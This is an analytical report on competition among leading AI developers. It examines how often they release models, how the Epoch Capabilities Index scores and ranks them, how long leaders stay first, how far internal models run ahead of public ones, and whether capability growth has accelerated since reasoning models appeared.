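# Competition among AI developers: its effects on the pace of progress and on public attention

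## What does it mean to say that AI developers are racing?

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each trains large general-purpose models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of data and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies release new models often, usually with test results that compare them with rivals' models, and journalists, executives and critics of the industry describe this as a race. Calling it a race implies that each company would move more slowly if it had no rivals. That may well be true, but frequent releases alone do not show it.

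### The developers and what they compete for

Five American laboratories are the best known: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Anthropic, which makes Claude; xAI, which makes Grok; and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They rent it from cloud companies, including Google, which therefore sells computing power to its own laboratory's competitors.

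The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. Many of their leading models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The leading American developers mostly keep their models closed and sell access to them.

The leading developers' models have similar ratings on the Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 and OpenAI's, in fourth place, had 1,481, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 53% of the time. A year earlier, 97 points separated the top four, a gap that would make the figure about 64%.

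AI developers compete most visibly for users and revenue. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, when Anthropic's revenue had just reached $5 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. By the end of April 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year, eight months ahead of its own target, and it had overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that the six leading Chinese firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

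Revenue attracts capital, which the companies spend on computing power. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The companies also compete for staff. OpenAI and Anthropic had both grown from small start-ups to thousands of employees by August 2025, though Google DeepMind still had more.

Developers are also competing to be the first to build much stronger AI. OpenAI has long aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

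These prizes reward speed to different degrees. Business customers who pick the wrong model can switch within months, and Axios found corporate IT teams avoiding long commitments for that reason. Many people in the industry expect several companies to prosper, in which case a developer that comes second loses some months of sales. But if the first company to reach much stronger AI gained a permanent advantage, its rivals could lose everything. A developer that believed this would have reason to hurry even at a heavy loss.

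### Three things people call "race dynamics"

People who say that AI developers are racing sometimes mean only that AI is advancing fast, which can happen without a race. A writer on the blog of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, compares this to a room of champions playing chess aggressively when all the prizes go to the winners at checkers. They are playing chess, but the incentives don't make it a chess tournament. Similarly, many people may be building AI very quickly although going fast does not serve even their own interests. Developers may also go fast for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as cheaper chips or a research method that happens to work.

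Other people use "racing" to refer to how easily a developer that is behind can catch up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and copy it. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, helps them catch up faster. In the paper's tests, an open-weight model took about eight and a half months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before it answers), released in September 2024. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, in under five months. Knowledge can spread like this even if no developer changes its plans because of a rival.

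The third meaning, and the subject here, is strategic reaction, in which each developer chooses its speed and timing in response to what its rivals do or what it expects them to do. Suppose a developer has a finished model and plans to test it until the end of April, then release it. In early March a rival releases a better model than any the developer sells, and large customers begin to ask about switching. The developer cuts the testing short and releases its model in the middle of March. The race brought the release forward by six weeks but did not make the model more capable. The effect is hard to measure, largely because outsiders can see the actual release date but rarely the planned one.

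A change that makes it easier for developers to catch up can even weaken their strategic reaction to one another. The blog post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* starts from a simple model in which an AI model that cost x to train is worth f(x) a day to a customer, and its author guesses that open models, if anything, weaken the race. If a free model that cost x is available, a customer will pay at most f(y) − f(x) a day for a closed model that cost y. A better free model therefore reduces what the closed developer can earn, but doesn't change the gain from spending one more dollar on training. This argument leaves out learning. A company far behind may study the open model, find itself near the front, and decide for the first time that the race is worth entering.

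### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

People mostly compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, scored 78% on a mock version of an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. Benchmarks also stop being useful, usually within one to three years, because a test on which every good model scores close to 100% can't be used to tell which is better.

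Benchmarks also have flaws. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks that found 2% to 42% of questions were invalid, depending on the benchmark. Test questions sometimes leak into training data, which inflates scores. The wording of the instructions also affects scores, and Epoch AI notes that the people who run benchmarks often don't report such settings.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to get around the problem of benchmarks wearing out by combining many of them into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where they first fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index now uses 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the work for the paper, and some of its researchers took part, though Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index describes it as an independent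 Epoch product.

The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of about 145. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty sharply but is of little use for comparing models far above or below it.

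A statistical procedure finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. Two models that took different tests can still be placed on the same scale if other models took both tests. Epoch then adjusts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Those numbers are arbitrary, and only differences between models are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, when the index began, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured by the time a human would need. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score, which can change slightly when new results for other models come in.

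Each score has a 90% credible interval, which means that, given the data and the method's assumptions, there is a 90% probability that the model's true position relative to the two anchor models lies inside it. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in Epoch AI's ranking with 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8), just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). If we treat the two errors as independent, the probability that Fable 5 was really the more capable model is about 60%. That assumption is only roughly right, because both scores depend on many of the same benchmarks. A change of leader on the index may therefore be little more than noise, though a rise of 20 points over several models is too large to explain that way.

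We also can't tell from the intervals whether one number is the right way to describe a model. There is decent evidence that it is, since Epoch AI finds that models' rankings on benchmarks from different fields agree fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.68, against 0.79 within a field. But the leading models are exceptions. GPT-6 Astra led the index in the autumn of 2026 with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found the same weakness in GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first on their own benchmark of professional work. A high score also doesn't guarantee satisfactory work in a real job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable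 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's offices, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

### Released models and internal models

The index mostly covers models that the public can use. Developers also use internal models that they have not released, and these can be well ahead. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They also estimate that, if Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before Claude Fable 5 came out in June. The newsletter *AI #172* wrote that week that the release gave the public a "Mythos-class model".

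A model can do a lot before it is announced. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, its *GPT-6 Astra* page reported that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI released the model in stages, first to a limited set of organisations and then, over a period of days, to paying subscribers.

The public frontier, meaning the best released models, can advance at a different rate from the true frontier, which includes unreleased models. If a laboratory that usually waits 200 days between the end of training and release cuts the wait to 50 because a rival is close, the public frontier jumps forward once, by 150 days' worth of progress. After that, it advances no faster than the underlying research. Anyone watching only the releases would see progress accelerate and might conclude that the race had sped up AI development, even though it had only shortened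 the delay before release.

### From competition to social change

The usual story about the AI race joins four claims together:

- Competition speeds up the work.
- Faster work appears as frequent small releases.
- Frequent small releases change how much the public notices.
- Public attention changes money, policy and society.

Release dates, benchmark scores and the volume of online discussion are all on record, but causal links between them have to be inferred. Any of the four claims can be false even if the other three are true.

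Competition might not speed up progress if it splits money and talent among many similar projects, or lowers the profits that would fund the next model. Progress could also be fast for reasons that would apply even if there were only one developer.

A developer that works faster may not put out many small releases. It may keep its advances inside the company or release them in one large jump. A developer can also release more models without progressing faster. One that gains 12 index points in a year makes the same progress whether it releases two models six points apart or twelve models one point apart. Counting releases therefore does not measure how fast AI is advancing.

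Public attention depends on more than the size of the improvement. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, drew attention because of its cost, even though it scored 139.7 on the index, below the 142.7 of OpenAI's o1 from the month before. According to Stanford HAI, major American technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in value after its release because some investors concluded that strong models might be much cheaper to build than they had thought.

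Attention and consequences may also occur independently of each other. A legislature may respond to an accident and ignore a product launch. The corporate buyers who keep their contracts short do so because the leading developer keeps changing, and they would have the same reason if the public had stopped following new models.

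## Are new models arriving faster and in smaller steps?

Developers now release models two to four times as often as they did in 2023, depending on the count. The gains are usually small. Since the end of 2024, each new leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index has typically scored about two points higher than the last. Small gains still add up quickly when they come every few weeks, and the size of a public release is a poor guide to how much progress a developer has made privately.

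### How often developers release models

In September 2026, an animated chart of model release dates spread on X and drew nearly a million views. It covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, and showed that together they released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported on the chart in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) and added its own count. Between the start of the year and 22 September, it found eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI, or one every 19 days. Including at least 28 more from ten Chinese developers reduced the average gap to a little over six days.

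The six-day figure mostly reflects how many companies there are. If ten companies each release a model every 100 days, a new one appears every ten days on average, even if no company is speeding up. In the same data, Anthropic released a flagship model every 33 days, OpenAI every 44 days, and the average Chinese developer about every 95 days. To see whether a developer is speeding up, we have to compare its release rate with its own earlier rate. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second, according to 新智元.

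SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) compared five developers' release rates over time, excluding point releases (minor updates to an existing model). By mid-2026 Anthropic was releasing six major models a year, about three times its earlier rate, and OpenAI was releasing five, more than double its earlier rate. Google's rate had been flat until a burst of releases in the spring, DeepSeek's was steady at about two a year, and Meta's had dropped to zero. SwiftAlerts concluded that only Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating.

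The count of zero for Meta looks like a mistake. Epoch AI's table of scored models includes Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, which scored 152.6 on the index, six points below the leader at the time. With annual counts this small, one missing model can change the conclusion about a developer. The distinction between a major version and a point release is also unclear, since SwiftAlerts counted GPT-5.5 as major.

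Counting all models, not just flagships, gives shorter gaps and a different trend. Epoch AI's table also lists small, cheap models and updates. In that table, the median gap between dates on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI released a model fell from 22 days in 2023 to 13 in 2024 and 7 in 2025, then rose to 9 in 2026 up to mid-August. The 2023 figure may be too high, because some older models probably lack enough benchmark results to get a score.

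| Source of the count | Models included | Gap in 2023 | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart reported by 新智元 | Major models from OpenAI and Anthropic | 73 days | 18 days |
| 新智元 | Flagships from OpenAI, Anthropic and ten Chinese developers | not counted | about 6 days |
| SwiftAlerts | Anthropic's major versions | about 180 days | about 60 days |
| Epoch AI's table | All scored models from five American developers | 22 days | 9 days |

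Developers clearly release models more often than they did in 2023, but the counts differ on whether the pace is still rising, and none of them shows why it rose. The possible reasons SwiftAlerts lists are more funding, better management, a simple decision to ship more often, and the current use of AI models to help build their successors.

### How long a model stays first

Most new models aren't the best in the world when they come out, so frequent releases don't necessarily mean that the leader changes often. Epoch AI measured how long each leader lasted by counting the days between the release of each model that topped the index and the release of the next. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The next longest leads were 98 days for o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Seventeen models led between February 2024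 and June 2026, and the median lead was about seven weeks.

GPT-4 stayed in first place so long because its rivals were far behind. The highest-scoring competitor of 2023, Anthropic's Claude Instant, scored five points lower, and OpenAI's own updates didn't beat the original either. But the exact length of the lead was partly luck. In the September version of Epoch's table, GPT-4 Turbo missed first place by 0.2 points in January 2024, and Claude 3 Opus took it by 0.3 points a month later. Slightly different scores would have ended the lead after 317 days or extended it to 392, both far longer than any later model's lead.

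News reports of these results can overstate how often the lead passes between companies. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead "has changed hands 17 times" since February 2024. The leading model did change 17 times, but in eight of those changes OpenAI replaced one of its own models. OpenAI led for all but 39 of the 539 days between the releases of o1 and Claude Fable 5. Google led for those 39 days, 16 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23 with Gemini 3 Pro. If we count by company, the completed leads since GPT-4 lasted from 16 to 216 days, with a median of about eleven weeks.

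OpenAI may still have been under pressure. It took the lead back from Gemini 3 Pro in just over three weeks, and might have moved more slowly if Google had been further behind. But a run of OpenAI models replacing each other looks the same in the data whether OpenAI was responding to rivals or selling each improvement as soon as it was ready.

Epoch AI counts any increase in the central score as a new lead, so recalculating old scores can reverse a close result. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. The data behind Epoch's lead-time analysis, which it announced on 8 July in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), put GPT-5.5 Pro back in front by 161.3 to 161.0. By September, Fable 5 was ahead again, though neither model had changed.

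### How large the steps are

The September table makes it possible to work out the size of each step, meaning the number of points by which a new leader beat the old one. It gives the following sequence from o1 to Claude Fable 5. (The first gap is six days longer than o1's lead in Epoch's earlier analysis, apparently because of a different release date for Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

| Leader | Release date | Score | Step | Days since previous leader |
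|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 23 |
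| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 47 |

The frontier rose 19.81 points in 11 steps from the first model to the last, a rate of 13.4 points a year. The mean step was 1.8 points and the median 2.0, and the steps came 49 days apart on average.

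These figures are tied together by arithmetic:

average step = total gain ÷ number of steps

= (total gain ÷ total time) × (total time ÷ number of steps)

= rate of progress × average gap.

The average step from one leader to the next is the rate of progress multiplied by the average time between new leaders, or 13.4 points a year × 49/365 of a year = 1.8 points. If the rate of progress and the frequency of new leaders had both doubled, the average step would still have been 1.8 points, and someone who looked only at step sizes would have missed the acceleration. Small steps can therefore occur at any rate of progress.

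Small steps can add up quickly. Epoch AI's early rule of thumb was that every five points corresponded to a doubling in the length of task a model can complete. If that held throughout, a step of 1.8 points would lengthen the tasks by about 28%, which a casual user could easily overlook, but eleven such steps would make them more than fifteen times as long.

### Have the steps shrunk?

The Decoder rightly describes the recent jumps as "faster but smaller" than those of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. We can't measure GPT-4's step properly because the public index doesn't score models from before 2023. But it was probably very large, since the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model, scored 13 points lower than GPT-4. The reasoning model o1-mini then raised the frontier by 6.6 points in September 2024, and o1 raised it by another 6.0 in December.

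In the months in between, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four steps in a row added only 0.3, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2 points. The average step is now less than a third of its late-2024 size but nearly twice its early-2024 size. The steps have not been getting smaller since o1 either. The first five in the table average 1.5 points and the last six average 2.0, although with so few steps the difference could easily be chance.

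I would put more weight on the two large steps than on any trend, because they are the only steps since GPT-4 that exceed the index's margin of error.

For each of the eleven later steps, the 90% interval of the new leader overlaps that of the model it replaced. (GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch fixes its score at 150, but that score lies inside its neighbours' intervals.) The overlap makes each step doubtful on its own, though it doesn't prove that the two models are equally good.

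If a change of leader counts only when the intervals no longer overlap, the leaders after o1 are o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. The average step rises to 4.0 points and the average gap to 111 days, both more than double the figures under Epoch's definition, while the rate of progress barely changes, at 13.1 points a year. "A new leader every seven weeks" therefore partly reflects how Epoch counts.

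The models released since June fit the same pattern. No model in Epoch's table beat Claude Fable 5 before mid-August, though OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came within a point and a half. In the autumn, Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-6 Astra at 166. Some of that gain may come from recalculation, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score had also risen, from 161 to 162. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026), reports that Epoch gave GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 the same score in November.

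The same launches compare differently on the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compiles from its own set of tests. Its points are not comparable with Epoch's. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra had taken the lead on Epoch's index, but it did not improve on its predecessor on this one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that ten weeks later GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points over GPT-6 Astra and took second place behind Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra made no gain on the company's separate index of coding ability.

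Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a step. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as "a new generation of intelligence", but the point release that followed was a larger advance on the Intelligence Index. SwiftAlerts' count leaves out point releases, so it would include Astra but not the release that followed.

### Why developers release in small steps

Close rivals give a developer reason to release models sooner. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by one index point a month, and a rival already sells a model two points better than anything the developer has on the market. If the developer waits a year, it can launch with a 12-point jump, but it has the weaker product until then. If it releases after three months, it moves one point ahead of the rival's current model. A developer with no close rival loses much less by waiting, since its customers have no better product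 to switch to.

It is hard to show that developers time their releases this way. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and heavily emphasized its low cost. 钛媒体's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*, a commentary on "release inflation", notes that some media described the launch as a surprise attack on Anthropic's price. But the commentary doubts that spoiling a rival's listing was reason enough. It points instead to OpenAI's operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, which gave the company its own reason to show that it could run models more cheaply.

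According to 钛媒体, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but stopped because of safety and alignment problems, worked on the model for another month and gave it a new version number. If rivalry was pushing OpenAI to hurry, it did not override these concerns.

Shared release dates are another possible sign of deliberate timing. Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day twice in 2026, on 5 February and 22 September. By then Anthropic had released models on about nine dates that year and OpenAI on about eight. If both had picked weekdays at random, we would expect 0.4 shared dates. Two is more than that, but it is a small count, and the expected number would be higher if both companies avoid Mondays and Fridays.

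Developers also make small releases because training a large model from scratch is slow and expensive, while further training of an existing one can produce a better version within weeks. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between late September and late November 2026. Selling each improvement as it comes, rather than saving them up, brings in revenue sooner and lets customers find faults that the developer can correct in the next version.

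Many of these improvements are in price and speed, which a capability index doesn't measure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results from fewer tokens, the pieces of text that developers charge for. Claude Fable 5.2 is cheaper than Fable 5.1 and up to 30% faster, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI then cut its price by 20% to match Anthropic's price per token.

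An index of the frontier can miss large drops in the cost of a given level of ability. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model in OpenAI's pair, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15% of the cost per task. It did not advance the frontier, but a business that couldn't afford GPT-6 Astra in September could buy much the same ability in November. The gains were uneven, and GPT-6.2 Sol did worse than its predecessor on the coding index, partly because its answers left out key facts more often.

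A third reason is that a developer may prefer to keep its best model for itself. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, called GPT-6 Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and wrote that it had made the team productive enough to bring some plans forward by six months. In *Living One Model Ahead*, the newsletter writer Liberty (2026) quotes the remark and argues that rivals who can buy only the public model may fall further behind.

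A developer whose unreleased model is better than any rival product has some reason to release just enough to stay competitive. If its internal model would score 170 and the best rival product scores 164, it could win customers with a release at 166 and keep the rest of its advantage private. There is no public evidence that a developer has deliberately done this. Holding back also has drawbacks, because an unreleased model earns nothing and a rival may catch up before it goes on sale.

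### How public steps can misstate internal progress

In September 2026, OpenAI's latest product understated the company's progress. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Five days later it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics about how fluids flow, and credited an unreleased model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

Claude Fable 5 shows roughly how large the distortion can be. At release it scored 162.5, only 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro. But Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic had finished training the underlying model, Mythos, by mid-February, when the leading public model, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156.2. If Mythos could already have scored 162.5, it was 6.3 points ahead of any public model, a step as large as the one to o1. OpenAI released two new leading models while Anthropic waited, and by June they had closed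 most of that gap.

That estimate is probably too high. Anthropic may have improved the model between February and June, and OpenAI presumably had unreleased models of its own, so the real gap between the two companies was smaller. Still, the same model could have looked like a 6-point leap or a 0.8-point refinement depending only on its release date.

Conversely, a developer whose internal models improve steadily by about one point a month will appear to make a breakthrough if it releases nothing for six months and then launches its latest version. To distinguish a real leap from several months of accumulated gains, outsiders would need scores for internal models at the time training finished. Developers have at least some of this information. Anthropic, for instance, runs its own version of Epoch AI's index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, but its scores can't be compared directly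 with the public ones.

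## Is AI capability as a whole advancing faster, and is competition the reason?

The best AI models have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before, at least in mathematics and programming. The main immediate cause was probably a new way of training models to reason. Competition may have helped bring that about, but nobody has yet separated its effect from the effects of other changes at the time.

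### How much faster models are improving

In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the scores of leading models on its capabilities index. The first line covers ten models that don't reason at length before answering, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, each the best of its kind when it came out. It rises by 6 points a year. The second covers thirteen reasoning models, from September 2024 to June 2026, and rises by 14 points a year. It also starts almost 5 points above the first line, so scores jumped suddenly and then rose faster.

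The faster trend continued after June. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch scored it at 166. The reasoning line, extended to that date, predicts a leading score of 165.3.

Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit doesn't prove that progress accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, to the data up to a certain date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, and repeated this with later dates. On three of four measures of capability, the pair of lines did best overall and a single straight line did clearly worse. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. Epoch also ran a version that filled in the days between releases, so that frequent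 releases would not be mistaken for faster progress, and reached the same conclusion.

The fourth measure was based on WeirdML, the test of machine-learning programming, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before the first reasoning models, so a change of speed would be hard to detect.

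One of the three accelerating measures comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

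A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon cannot necessarily do every two-hour job, because most of the tasks are self-contained programming problems that a computer can mark, and the people who set the times were new to the project, as a freelancer would be.

METR originally found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In January it recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026). The doubling time over the whole period was still 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it was 131 days, down from an earlier estimate of 165. A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and one every 131 days multiplies it by 6.9. Epoch's index, rising 14 points a year, implies a similar doubling time of 130 days if five points correspond to one doubling.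 The two estimates are not fully independent, because the five-point rule came from comparing the index with task lengths.

Time horizons have become hard to measure as models have improved. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under 2 hours to over 20. By May 2026 METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where judgement mattered. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its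 staff considered none of them useful.

It is too early to say that AI capability as a whole has accelerated. Epoch warns that its three accelerating measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Other abilities may have improved at the old rate. METR's tests of judgement don't settle the question either, because they show how good models were in late 2026 but not how quickly they had improved.

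### When the speed-up began

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, dates the acceleration to 8 April 2024, when progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had ended GPT-4's long lead 39 days earlier, and the first reasoning models didn't come out until 12 September 2024. If progress really sped up that spring, reasoning models can't have started it, and the arrival of a serious rival to OpenAI looks like a better explanation.

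The date is very uncertain. Epoch estimated it from only 17 leading models, and its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Reasoning models can't be ruled out as a cause, even though the interval ends just before the first ones appeared, because the method probably pushes the date too early.

The reason is that Epoch required the two lines to meet at the date of the change, and a bent line like that can't represent a sudden jump. If scores jump by 5 points in September, the best-fitting bent line has to bend upwards months beforehand to reach the new level in time. Epoch's later fit, which did not require the lines to meet, shows roughly how large this effect is. If we extend its reasoning line backwards, it crosses the other line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. So we should expect an estimate of around April 2024 even if nothing changed until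 September.

There is some evidence that models without long reasoning also began improving faster in 2024. In Epoch's September table, the best score rose by only 0.3 points during the year GPT-4 led. The best score among models without long reasoning rose by 11 points in the next year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year doesn't show this change. I wouldn't put much weight on the change, since each score could be wrong by several points. Developers may also have been using some of the new training methods on these models before they released any reasoning models.

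Even if progress did speed up in the spring of 2024, the timing is only weak evidence that competition was the cause. The dates fit an explanation in which OpenAI's rivals spent a year hurrying to catch up with GPT-4, one of them succeeded, and OpenAI then had to work harder to stay ahead, but they would fit almost as well if that explanation were false.

One problem is that GPT-4 losing first place and the frontier starting to rise are nearly the same event. The best score on the index can't rise until a new model beats the leader, so the frontier was flat while GPT-4 led and had to start rising when Anthropic's model beat it, whatever Anthropic's reasons for building that model. If OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 with a better model of its own that February, the rise would have started on the same date without a rival.

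The gap of 39 days is also too short for much of a reaction. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it, so the models it released in April and May 2024 were probably well under way before Claude 3 Opus appeared. OpenAI may have released them sooner because of Claude 3 Opus, but is unlikely to have designed them in response. Competition could have started to have an effect earlier, when other companies saw the success of ChatGPT in late 2022. But if the effect could take a year or more to appear, many other events would fit the timing too.

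### More computing power

Developers have historically increased the computing power used to train their models by three to four times a year, according to an estimate cited in the blog post *METR Time Horizons*. This steady growth helps explain why models keep improving, but it produces steady progress rather than acceleration.

Suppose that the index rises by the same number of points each time computing power doubles. If growth of 3.5 times a year produced 6 points a year, then 14 points a year would take growth of 3.5^(14/6), or about 19 times a year. Nothing suggests that computing power has grown that fast. Anthropic's spending on computing has risen by a little over four times a year since 2023, on the estimates given earlier. Spending is only a rough guide, because some of it pays for serving customers and a dollar buys more computing than it used to, but the gap between 4 and 19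 is large.

METR reached a similar conclusion with better data when it studied Anthropic's progress in 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's recent acceleration.

Computing power may still have been necessary. A reasoning model uses far more of it per question than an ordinary model, so a developer with few chips could not have offered one to millions of people.

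### Training models to reason

Developers produce reasoning models mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Over many problems, the model learns to work through intermediate steps, notice mistakes and try again. This method works best where a program can easily check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

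The evidence for this explanation is fairly strong. Epoch compared curves and got the best predictions by treating reasoning models as a separate group that started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The acceleration is clearest in the fields where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch found no visible acceleration on WeirdML, where it thinks developers did little reinforcement learning.

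Epoch can't say which part of the change mattered most, though. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, and letting models write out long chains of reasoning.

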